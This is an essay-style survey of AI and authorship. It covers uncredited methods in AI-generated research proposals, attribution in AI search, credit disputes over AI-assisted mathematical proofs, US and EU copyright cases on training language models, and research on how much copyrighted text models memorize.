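Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, came closer to measuring harm to authors. They asked 13 researchers in language processing to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on topics the researchers knew well. Earlier teams had published the other 14 as examples of what AI could do.

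The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies. Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%, as plagiarised by this standard. Including six more cases in which no author could confirm the claim would raise the figure to 36%.

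Experts who are told to presume plagiarism are more likely to find it, and source authors did lower four of the scores by two points or more. Those authors aren't neutral either, since most people like to see their influence recognised. More importantly, the experts scored no proposals by human researchers under the same instructions. Researchers also reinvent published methods, so the 24% doesn't show that models are worse. Still, at that rate, a user who adopts such a proposal without checking takes a serious risk of publishing someone else's method.

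Gupta and Pruthi found that copying was hard to detect with the tools they tried. They had GPT-4o disguise published papers as new proposals. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, each caught none of 36. Language models caught about 89% when they were given the original paper, but only 51% to 69% when they had to search for it. So most of the difficulty lies in finding the right paper, which a careful user has to do. Newer models probably search better.

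### Rewording and loose citation

One confirmed case shows how rewording can hide a source. An AI-written proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" matches a 2023 paper step by step, but it replaces the paper's term "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph". The paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs. Reviewers in an earlier study had missed the resemblance.

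Copyright doesn't protect a method, so new wording can remove any infringement here without removing the plagiarism. Wührl and colleagues likewise argue that even if AI companies succeed in avoiding verbatim copies, the output may still be plagiarism.

A low score from a plagiarism checker doesn't rule out plagiarism. In *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), researchers ran Turnitin on answers from a GPT-3 model they had fine-tuned on philosophical writing. Turnitin reported 5% similarity, below the 10% to 15% considered ordinary, and the only matches with the training texts were stock phrases of analytic philosophers. Yet the answers resembled those texts in style and philosophical content, which the researchers thought was at least arguably plagiarism.

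AI search tools name sources, but Friedmann thinks many of them do it badly, and calls the result "semi-plagiarism". The answer comes with a list of sources, but readers can't always tell which source supports which part. Google's AI Overviews present their sources more like a reading list than footnotes. Perplexity, an AI search company, ties sources to particular passages, but through tiny numbered buttons.

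Friedmann's main example is a *Forbes* report from June 2024 on a secretive drone project run by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The next day Perplexity sent its subscribers a repackaged version and made an AI-generated podcast from it, crediting *Forbes* only through small "F" buttons. According to *Forbes*, the podcast ranked above the magazine's own coverage in Google's search results.

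Friedmann compares AI search to a librarian who used to direct visitors to the shelves and now answers every question at the entrance, so nobody goes in. He collects estimates of lost visits that range from a 15% worldwide fall in click-throughs over a year to losses of 30% to 90% at ten large technology publications. Other causes, such as changes to Google's rankings, may account for part of these losses.

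The term "semi-plagiarism" covers two complaints that need different remedies. If readers can't tell which source supports a claim, the tool has given poor credit, which could be fixed by linking each sentence to its source. If the sources lose visits, that is an economic harm, which even perfect footnotes wouldn't prevent. A good encyclopedia article also saves people from reading the books it cites, and that isn't usually considered plagiarism. Still, a credit that nobody clicks may be worth little to a publisher that depends on advertising.

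### Can a model plagiarise?

Gupta and Pruthi read too much into the output when they suggest that a model may have "learned to disguise existing work as novel research". The system was meant to produce new research ideas, so a model that imitates proposals well will produce something that looks new, including new names for old parts. Dongwon Lee, a researcher on the GPT-2 study, gave Penn State a simpler explanation: people taught models to mimic human writing without teaching them how to avoid plagiarism.

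Whether a model can plagiarise depends on the definition. Lee and colleagues define plagiarism as reuse without permission or citation. Their definition doesn't require intent, so a program can plagiarise. The US rules on research misconduct require at least recklessness, and a program has no state of mind to judge.

Uncredited authors have a complaint whether or not the omission is called plagiarism. A newspaper that drops a reporter's byline through a printing error still owes the reporter a correction, even though it didn't mean to deceive anyone. But someone has to make the correction, and a model can't be shamed or dismissed. Saying that a model leaves authors uncredited is therefore clearer, with the accusation of plagiarism kept for people who present its output as original when they knew better or didn't check. Mossel's phrase "automated plagiarism" is still useful in one respect,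 because if the misattribution comes from how the system works, a company that knows this can't dismiss every case as an accident.

Much of what models write needs no credit. Mossel concedes that no one has to be credited for common knowledge. Wührl and colleagues describe a scale that runs from "grass is green" to newsworthy claims, with a large grey area between them. Frye, who thinks models mostly repeat conventional wisdom, would put nearly everything they write at the "grass is green" end. The cases that Gupta and Pruthi confirmed don't belong there, because an expert could trace the method to a handful of papers. It seems reasonable to apply the same test to the grey area and require credit when an expert could name the few works an idea came from.

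### New theorems and older methods

Mathematics offers the best check on the claim that models only retrieve, because a problem is either open or already solved. Early results fit Mossel's view. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős problem 397, which an AI had seemed to solve, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

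*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open. It dealt with 13 of them, of which eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed new. The survey also counts entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, with data up to June 2026. In 57 cases the AI worked largely alone and nobody has found comparable earlier work. In another 24, someone found such work afterwards. So about three in ten of the results that first appeared new had a precedent, though a precedent doesn't prove that the model used it.

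The 57 may shrink further. After an AI system called Aristotle proved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, a forum user known for finding forgotten solutions searched for an earlier one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) still acknowledges that nobody can rule one out.

It has become much harder to believe that retrieval explains everything. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems selected in advance, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

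In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. There was no earlier proof to copy. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions one other attempt, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which takes a different approach and which Masullo himself says is far from ready.

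This refutes the claim that models can only repeat what others have written, but it doesn't refute the complaint about credit, because a new theorem can rest on someone else's unacknowledged method. Mathematicians raised that objection in August 2026, when OpenAI released ten results by Astra. Howlett reported on two of the results in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

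The first result tightened the limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. According to Howlett, the proof relies on an argument from a 2016 paper by the mathematician Steven Miller and a collaborator, and OpenAI presented that argument as its own. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, complained that OpenAI mentioned proper citation in its announcement and then fell far short of it. He told Howlett that the omissions looked deliberate and pointed to research misconduct.

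A missing citation doesn't show that anyone knew of the 2016 paper, but people had a chance to look for it. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that humans prepared the manuscripts together with the model. They at least failed to check. Miller's complaint about credit can be justified even if the result is new.

The second result answered an old question about groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. The question was whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way, and Astra found one that they can't. The key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper. He blamed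 the publicity, because the press release had said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI has since corrected the wording.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also builds on published work. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step is valid, but not who thought of it first. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) supplies some of the missing credit with a working guide that lists the published results the Lean proof uses. A list like this can include theorems that have names and references, but it is more likely to miss a borrowed strategy, which is what Miller says OpenAI took from him.

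A literature search can't find earlier work that is unpublished. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Axios reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians and asked whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on discoveries they haven't yet published. If a model ever passed on an idea that a researcher had typed into it, the researcher might have only a chat log to prove it.

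## Whether training on copyrighted text needs permission

A company can't train a language model on a book without copying it. Someone has to download or scan the book, remove clutter such as page numbers, and split the text into tokens for the model to process. Most of these steps create another copy. Only the rightsholder may make copies, so a developer without a licence needs a legal exception, which in the United States would have to be fair use.

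Congress hasn't said whether fair use covers training, and the courts have only partly settled the question. Two trial judges ruled on language models in June 2025, and an appeals court ruled in September 2026 on a search tool that generated no text of its own. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026), judges increasingly agree that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, which favours fair use, but they disagree sharply about other issues.

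### The two sides, factor by factor

Developers and rightsholders describe training differently, and both descriptions can be true of the same model. Developers say they copy text to extract patterns from it. They argue that the copies are an intermediate step that no reader sees, and that the finished model serves a different purpose from the books and articles it was trained on. Rightsholders say that companies copied whole works for profit, often from pirate sites, to build a product that generates competing text.

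Developers have their strongest argument on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. Courts ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose and doesn't simply replace the original. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), government lawyers supporting OpenAI argued that a news article informs or entertains readers, while a developer copies it to build a model that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. They relied heavily on a 2015 appeals court ruling about Google Books. Google had scanned millions of whole books so that people could search them and read short snippets, and the court ruled that this was fair use.

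In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, the law professor Sag (2026) compares training to search engines, reverse engineering and plagiarism detection. Courts have allowed these uses because a machine copies the text but doesn't ordinarily pass the author's expression on to the public. For example, Turnitin stores student essays so it can check later ones against them, and in 2009 an appeals court held that this was fair use even though the students had objected.

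News publishers argue that training on their articles, and using them to answer questions, serves the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers, according to PayAuthors' summary, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which made it harder to defend a commercial use that shares the original's purpose unless the copier had a good reason to copy. They say OpenAI had none, because the defendants' own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to learn to generalise. That admission could also help OpenAI, because if the articles contributed little, training on them probably did little to make ChatGPT a competitor.

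The second factor, the nature of the work, favours novelists more than newspapers, but it rarely decides a case.

The third factor is the amount copied. Rightsholders point out that developers copy entire works. Developers reply, again citing the Google Books case, that the relevant amount is how much text reaches the public. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats.

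The fourth factor, the effect on the market, causes the most disagreement. If a chatbot gave readers a whole article, copyright law would clearly recognise the publisher's lost sales as harm. Rightsholders also count as harm the fees that developers would have paid for permission to train. Developers call this circular, since nobody owes a fee unless the law requires permission. The newest and broadest claim is market dilution, the theory that large amounts of machine-written text can harm the market for a work even when no output copies it.

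### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, including Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept the digital copies in a permanent library and selected some for training.

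Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco considered each use separately in June 2025. He found that training was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". The writers hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, and he made clear that the case would have been different if they had. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one. Keeping the pirated books was not fair, because Anthropic had acquired a library without paying for it, which directly replaced sales. A plan to train on some of the books didn't excuse this.

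Alsup objected to how Anthropic acquired and kept the books, and he treated training as a separate use. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the ruling as permission to train on legally purchased books but not on pirated ones, which is good practical advice but leaves out that distinction.

The damages could still have been ruinous. US law allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. (The minimum can drop to $200 for an innocent infringer.) The case covered 482,460 books, so the maximum was about $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. In its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that this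 is four times $750, which is both the usual minimum and the most common award.

Most of the seven million downloads led to no payment, because many were duplicates and the settlement covers only books registered with the U.S. Copyright Office within set deadlines. Owners of other books keep their right to sue, but without timely registration they generally can't claim the fixed damages that made this case so valuable. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the covered works, and only 350 people or companies had validly opted out.

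Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. She cut the lawyers' fees to about $102 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Two law firms she left out of the fee award have appealed, as Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports. The first payments were expected in the week of November 23, according to the settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. These would be about 70% of each award, or roughly $2,100 for a $3,000 book, and many authors have to share that with a publisher. The rest will follow once Anthropic pays its final instalment into the fund.

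The $1.5 billion settlement covers Anthropic's past downloading and copying of listed books, up to August 25, 2025, and is not a price for training on a book. Owners can still sue over Claude's outputs and anything Anthropic does later, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The Authors Guild notes that, according to Anthropic, no text from those two pirate libraries was in the training data of any model it has released commercially.

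### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta too had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for the right to use their work.

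The authors lost because they had argued the wrong kinds of harm. They said Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but the evidence showed only short fragments. They also claimed lost licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular. He thought they could have won by arguing market dilution, but they had barely mentioned it and offered no useful evidence of it. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the ruling as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning because of "poor lawyering". The decision binds only the thirteen authors. As of July 2026 they hadn't appealed the fair use ruling, and the court had scheduled a trial on other issues.

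To see how dilution works, suppose that 1,000 gardening guides share 100,000 buyers a year, so the average guide sells 100 copies. People then use a model to write 4,000 more, none of which copies a sentence from the old ones. If the number of buyers stays the same and the new guides sell as well as the old, the average drops to 20 copies. An ordinary infringement claim against the new guides would fail. Under Chhabria's theory, a court could still count the average loss of 80 sales per old guide against a developer that had trained its model on the old guides without permission.

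Chhabria expected less harm to well-known authors than to newcomers trying to get noticed, because readers who want the next book by a famous novelist won't accept a substitute.

The Department of Justice argued against the theory at length. It pointed out that Chhabria had adopted the theory without hearing arguments from either side, and that he had acknowledged it had never made a difference in a case before. It also said that copyright protects an author's expression but doesn't give anyone ownership of a genre, so a competing article that takes no protected expression can't cause the kind of market harm that counts. Sag found this persuasive and has argued for years that copyright does not protect authors from competition as such.

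The government's lawyers also cited the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. By Chhabria's logic, they wrote, she would have owed Hemingway something each time she published. Alsup had made much the same point about teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria replied in his ruling that teaching a child doesn't give one person the means to produce countless competing books at almost no cost. The Didion example also supports the lawyers' argument less than they claim. Typing out a few stories for private study would probably be fair even if dilution counted, because one young writer can't flood a market.

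Causation is a harder problem for rightsholders. A model trained on 999 of the 1,000 gardening guides would write just as well as one trained on all of them, so the owner of any one guide can't easily show that copying it caused lost sales. The owner can reply that the fourth factor lets courts consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. Even then, a developer might show that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text would produce just as many competing guides. In that case, the harm would come from the technology, and requiring permission would do little to prevent it. Nobody tested this in *Kadrey*, so Chhabria's confidence that rightsholders will usually win looks premature.

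### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

The first US appeals court to rule on fair use and AI training found against the developer. The case concerned Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Its editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters owns the headnotes.

The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search tool to answer legal questions in plain language. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), ROSS asked for a licence to train on Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judges' opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". LegalEase's writers had based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great"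 answer was usually the passage that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. ROSS's program therefore learned from the editors' choice of passages as well as their wording.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left fair use to a jury but changed his mind in February 2025. He had compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions. For 2,243 of them, the memo's question resembled the headnote so closely, and the opinion so little, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Bibas considered the use commercial and not transformative. He also found that it threatened Westlaw's existing business and, as Ohio State University Libraries explain, a potential market for AI training data. Alsup and Chhabria later rejected that second kind of harm in their own cases.

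The table shows how the three trial judges weighed each factor. "For" means in favour of fair use.

| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For | Against | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | For |
| Amount copied | For | Against | For | For |
| Market effect | For | Against | For, on the evidence | Against |
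| **Result** | Fair | Not fair | Fair | Not fair |

In every column, the result matches the judge's view of purpose and market effect. ROSS won on the other two factors but lost the case.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Bibas's decision on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough to be protected, and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose while trying to become a direct competitor. ROSS had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, recounts that ROSS had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

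The ruling doesn't settle whether training a language model is fair. ROSS's tool could only return passages that judges had already written. The main argument for calling a language model transformative is that it creates new text for thousands of purposes, most of them unrelated to any particular work in its training data. ROSS couldn't make that argument, because its tool did roughly what Westlaw did. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court was careful to say this was not a generative AI case. The decision also doesn't bind courts in New York or California.

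Lawyers still disagree about how far the decision's reasoning extends. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to authors' work and has supported OpenAI in court, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied "merger" and did a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection is serious for headnotes, because Westlaw tells its editors to be brief and generally to follow the court's own language. But it wouldn't help a developer that trained on novels, since there are countless ways to write one.

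The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, draws the opposite lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The facts support this view well. ROSS never showed its users a headnote, so its copies were as intermediate as any developer's, and it lost anyway. Developers therefore can't rely only on the copying being hidden from users. They also have to show that their product serves a different purpose from the copied works, which is easier for a chatbot that drafts emails than for one that answers questions about the day's news.

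Four weeks before the appeal decision, the Department of Justice told the New York court that a copy made only for training doesn't substitute for the original. ROSS cited the statement to the Third Circuit, and Thomson Reuters replied that it didn't support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The two positions can be reconciled because the government was writing about language models, but its sharp separation of training from the finished product fits poorly with a decision that depended on what ROSS meant to sell.

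### Two parts of the US government disagree

The U.S. Copyright Office published its analysis in May 2025, a month before the first rulings on language models. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some wouldn't. It considered research and analysis that produced no competing text likely to be fair. It said that a company using huge amounts of copyrighted work to make competing content went beyond the established limits of fair use, particularly if it had obtained the work illegally. The Office also endorsed the theory of market dilution, while acknowledging that courts had not yet tested it. It preferred to let voluntary licensing develop before Congress stepped in.

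The Office released the report as a "pre-publication" version. The next day, President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, who has challenged her removal in court. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* compares the report with the government's later position, which is nearly the opposite.

In its March 2026 recommendations for AI legislation, the White House said that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law. It encouraged Congress to consider ways for rightsholders to license their work collectively, but not to decide when developers need a licence. On September 1, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in its copyright litigation. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) says this appears to be the government's first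 intervention in the many lawsuits over AI training.

Some of the Department of Justice's arguments concern policy more than copyright. It warned that a licence requirement would slow American developers while foreign rivals ignored it. It also said that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, which would go mostly to old media companies with large archives. The argument about fees is sensible but incomplete, because large companies can also survive a $1.5 billion settlement more easily than small ones, and a small developer might prefer a known fee to years of uncertainty.

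The Justice Department took no position in the separate dispute over whether licensing could work at all. Sag thinks it can't work at the scale developers need. Collecting societies can manage millions of rights in music, but a leading model is trained on trillions of tokens, and the licensing deals in the news cover a tiny share of that. A developer could still license books and newspapers without finding the owner of every forum post, so the difficulty of licensing everything doesn't justify forgoing licenses altogether.

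Neither document binds a judge. The Department of Justice told the court that the Copyright Office's view deserved no deference, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves. By the same reasoning, the court owes the Justice Department no deference either. Sag calls the filing a huge victory for OpenAI but adds that the judge is free to ignore it.

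### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined these and similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September 2026 both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide points without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts. As of early December 2026 he had not ruled.

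On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The filmmaker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined briefs for the rightsholders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the American Library Association supported OpenAI. Writers are on both sides, since the Authors Guild is suing and Authors Alliance supports the defendants. Brian Frye, who filed a brief with the journalist Ron Suskind, also supports the defendants, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

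The publishers say that their case involves 10.8 million works and that the law entitles them to damages for each article. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion. Stein could reduce that figure considerably by finding some works ineligible or by counting a whole newspaper issue as one work.

OpenAI also argues that publishers implicitly allowed training by putting articles online. According to PayAuthors, publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" regime and that they objected anyway, in their terms of use, by blocking AI companies' crawlers, and by suing. A publisher that blocked a crawler has a good answer to the claim that it consented.

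Stein doesn't have to treat all of OpenAI's copying alike. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked him to distinguish training ChatGPT's models, which it thinks was probably fair, from fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, which it thinks probably isn't. That distinction makes sense under both Alsup's approach and the Third Circuit's. A model trained on old articles can serve many purposes, but a chatbot that fetches today's article and restates it gives readers a reason not to visit the newspaper.

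The losing side is likely to appeal Stein's decision. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) lists similar cases against Google, Stability AI and NVIDIA, so other judges may reach different conclusions before the Supreme Court considers the question.

### Europe's opt-out

The European Union has a specific written rule on this, while the United States relies on the four-factor fair use test. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including commercial companies, copy it for text and data mining (using software to analyse text for patterns) unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Universities and other research organisations have a separate exception that rightsholders can't opt out of. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models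 to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory introduction, says this should apply wherever the training took place if the company offers the model in the EU. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, sees a direct conflict with the US government's position. A win for OpenAI in New York would therefore not free it from European opt-outs. The EU system is clearer than fair use, but rightsholders have to opt out themselves, and doing so can't remove an article from a model already trained on it.

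### Credit hardly counts

None of the four fair use factors concerns whether the copier named the author. Alsup wouldn't have excused Anthropic's pirated library even if Claude had cited every book in it, and Chhabria wouldn't have required Meta to pay just because Llama left out the authors' names. In nineteen pages defending training, the Department of Justice didn't consider whether ChatGPT credits anyone. The *Bartz* settlement gives owners money and requires files to be destroyed, but it gives them no right to have Claude mention their books. The EU's mining exception doesn't require credit either, although under EU law people who quote a work are generally expected to name its author.

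Credit can matter indirectly, because a chatbot that links to a newspaper may send it some readers and so reduce the harm to its market. A judge would consider that effect rather than the credit itself. The news publishers also complain that OpenAI designed its software to remove authors' names and copyright notices from articles. That complaint depends on a separate part of copyright law, so OpenAI could lose on it even if training is fair use.

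Concerns about copyright and plagiarism can conflict. A model that answers from its weights usually credits nobody, but it has the better fair use argument. A chatbot that fetches a newspaper article and links to it gives the newspaper credit, but the Wikimedia Foundation considers this practice probably unlawful.

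## How much copyrighted text models reproduce

In October 2019, the US Patent and Trademark Office asked whether copyright law dealt adequately with AI systems that learn from protected works. OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*, written by four employees before the company released GPT-3, argued that training is fair use, partly because well-constructed models "generally do not regenerate, in any nontrivial portion, unaltered data" from a single training text. It added that nobody could read a specific web page from the training text by studying the system or its outputs.

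OpenAI treated the regeneration of training text as a defect called overfitting, in which a program memorizes its examples instead of learning the patterns behind them. It compared such a model to a program that can repeat sentences it has heard but can't form new ones. OpenAI conceded that an infringing output "remains possible" but considered it an unlikely accident, which courts could handle as they would if a person had written the text.

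The claim that well-constructed models generally don't reproduce unaltered text is hard to disprove. "Generally" allows for exceptions, "unaltered" leaves out near-copies, and a defender could always say that a model that copies wasn't well constructed. The claim is still worth testing because fair use depends partly on how much of a work reaches the public. When Judges Alsup and Chhabria ruled on fair use, neither had evidence that a model had output long passages of the writers' books.

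### What it means to memorize a text

*The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a law article by Grimmelmann and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper, defines a text as memorized if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. The article calls it extraction when a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy, and regurgitation when the model outputs one, whatever the user intended.

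Models memorize text during training, so a user who extracts a passage only reveals something that was already in the model. But if a researcher tries and fails to extract a book, the model may still have memorized it, and a different prompt might bring it out. Extraction experiments therefore tend to give a lower limit on what a model has memorized.

How often a text is repeated in the training data strongly affects whether a model memorizes it. Each time the model trains on a passage, its weights shift slightly to make that passage more likely. One shift makes little difference, and training on other texts may partly undo it. But a famous paragraph may appear in pirated copies, reviews, fan sites and school worksheets, and each appearance shifts the weights in the same direction. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*,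 found that when a sequence appeared ten times in the training text, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that appeared once.

### The 50-token test

The standard test uses 100 consecutive tokens from a text in the model's training data. A researcher gives the model the first 50 and has it pick the most probable token at each step. The extraction succeeds if the next 50 tokens it generates match the original exactly. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), this is the most common method in research and in the reports developers publish with new models.

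Fifty tokens is roughly 37 English words, and researchers generally don't accept a shorter match as evidence of memorization. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, illustrates why with the phrase "two cups on the table". Suppose a novel contains those five words and a model writes them in a kitchen scene. They are ordinary English, and the model could easily have produced them without ever being trained on the novel. Now suppose the same (invented) novel contains this:

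> The ferryman counted his coins twice, once for the tax and once for his mother, who believed that any money left uncounted overnight would find its way to the river and pay for someone else's crossing.

If the model continues the previous page with those 38 words in that order, coincidence is no longer a reasonable explanation.

A rough calculation shows how quickly coincidence becomes implausible. Assume that a model that has never seen a passage still gets each next token right half the time, which is generous for fiction. Its chance of matching $n$ tokens in a row is then

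$$P(n) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

If a model has a 50% chance of getting each token of a passage right, given the tokens before it, its chance of reproducing 5 tokens exactly is 1 in 32, and its chance of reproducing 50 is about 1 in a quadrillion. Over 100 tries, it has a 96% chance of reproducing the 5 tokens at least once, but still only about a 1 in 11 trillion chance of reproducing the 50.

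The calculation fails for predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers. It also fails if the prompt contains the answer, because repeating a sentence on request shows only that a chatbot can follow instructions.

The test can also miss copying, because a model that reproduces a page but changes one word in every thirty may never match 50 consecutive tokens. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also counted near-exact copies and found significantly more extraction than the exact test does.

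Researchers use the 50-token threshold as a standard of scientific evidence, and it has no special standing in copyright law. A model could meet it by reproducing a newsletter sign-up notice that nobody would sue over, while a poet could object to the copying of a 20-word poem that is too short to meet it.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

GPT-2, which OpenAI used as its example in the comment, did regenerate some of its training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) had it generate large amounts of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 of them were. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that memorization increases with model size, prompt length and the number of times a text is repeated in the training data. Developers were making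 their models much larger at the time, so the problem was likely to grow.

Most early studies took random samples of the training text and reported an average rate of memorization. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that this doesn't answer copyright questions, which are about particular works. Suppose a model has memorized one novel completely and nothing from 199 others of the same length. The average is 0.5%, which sounds negligible even though the model has memorized one copyright owner's entire novel.

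Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the book's first few words, it generated more than 300 pages almost verbatim.

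Llama 3.1 70B's memorization of a novel contradicts OpenAI's statement that nobody could use a model to read a particular work from its training text. Llama 3.1 70B also writes new text competently, so a model can both learn the patterns of a language and memorize a novel. This undermines the comparison with a program that can only repeat sentences.

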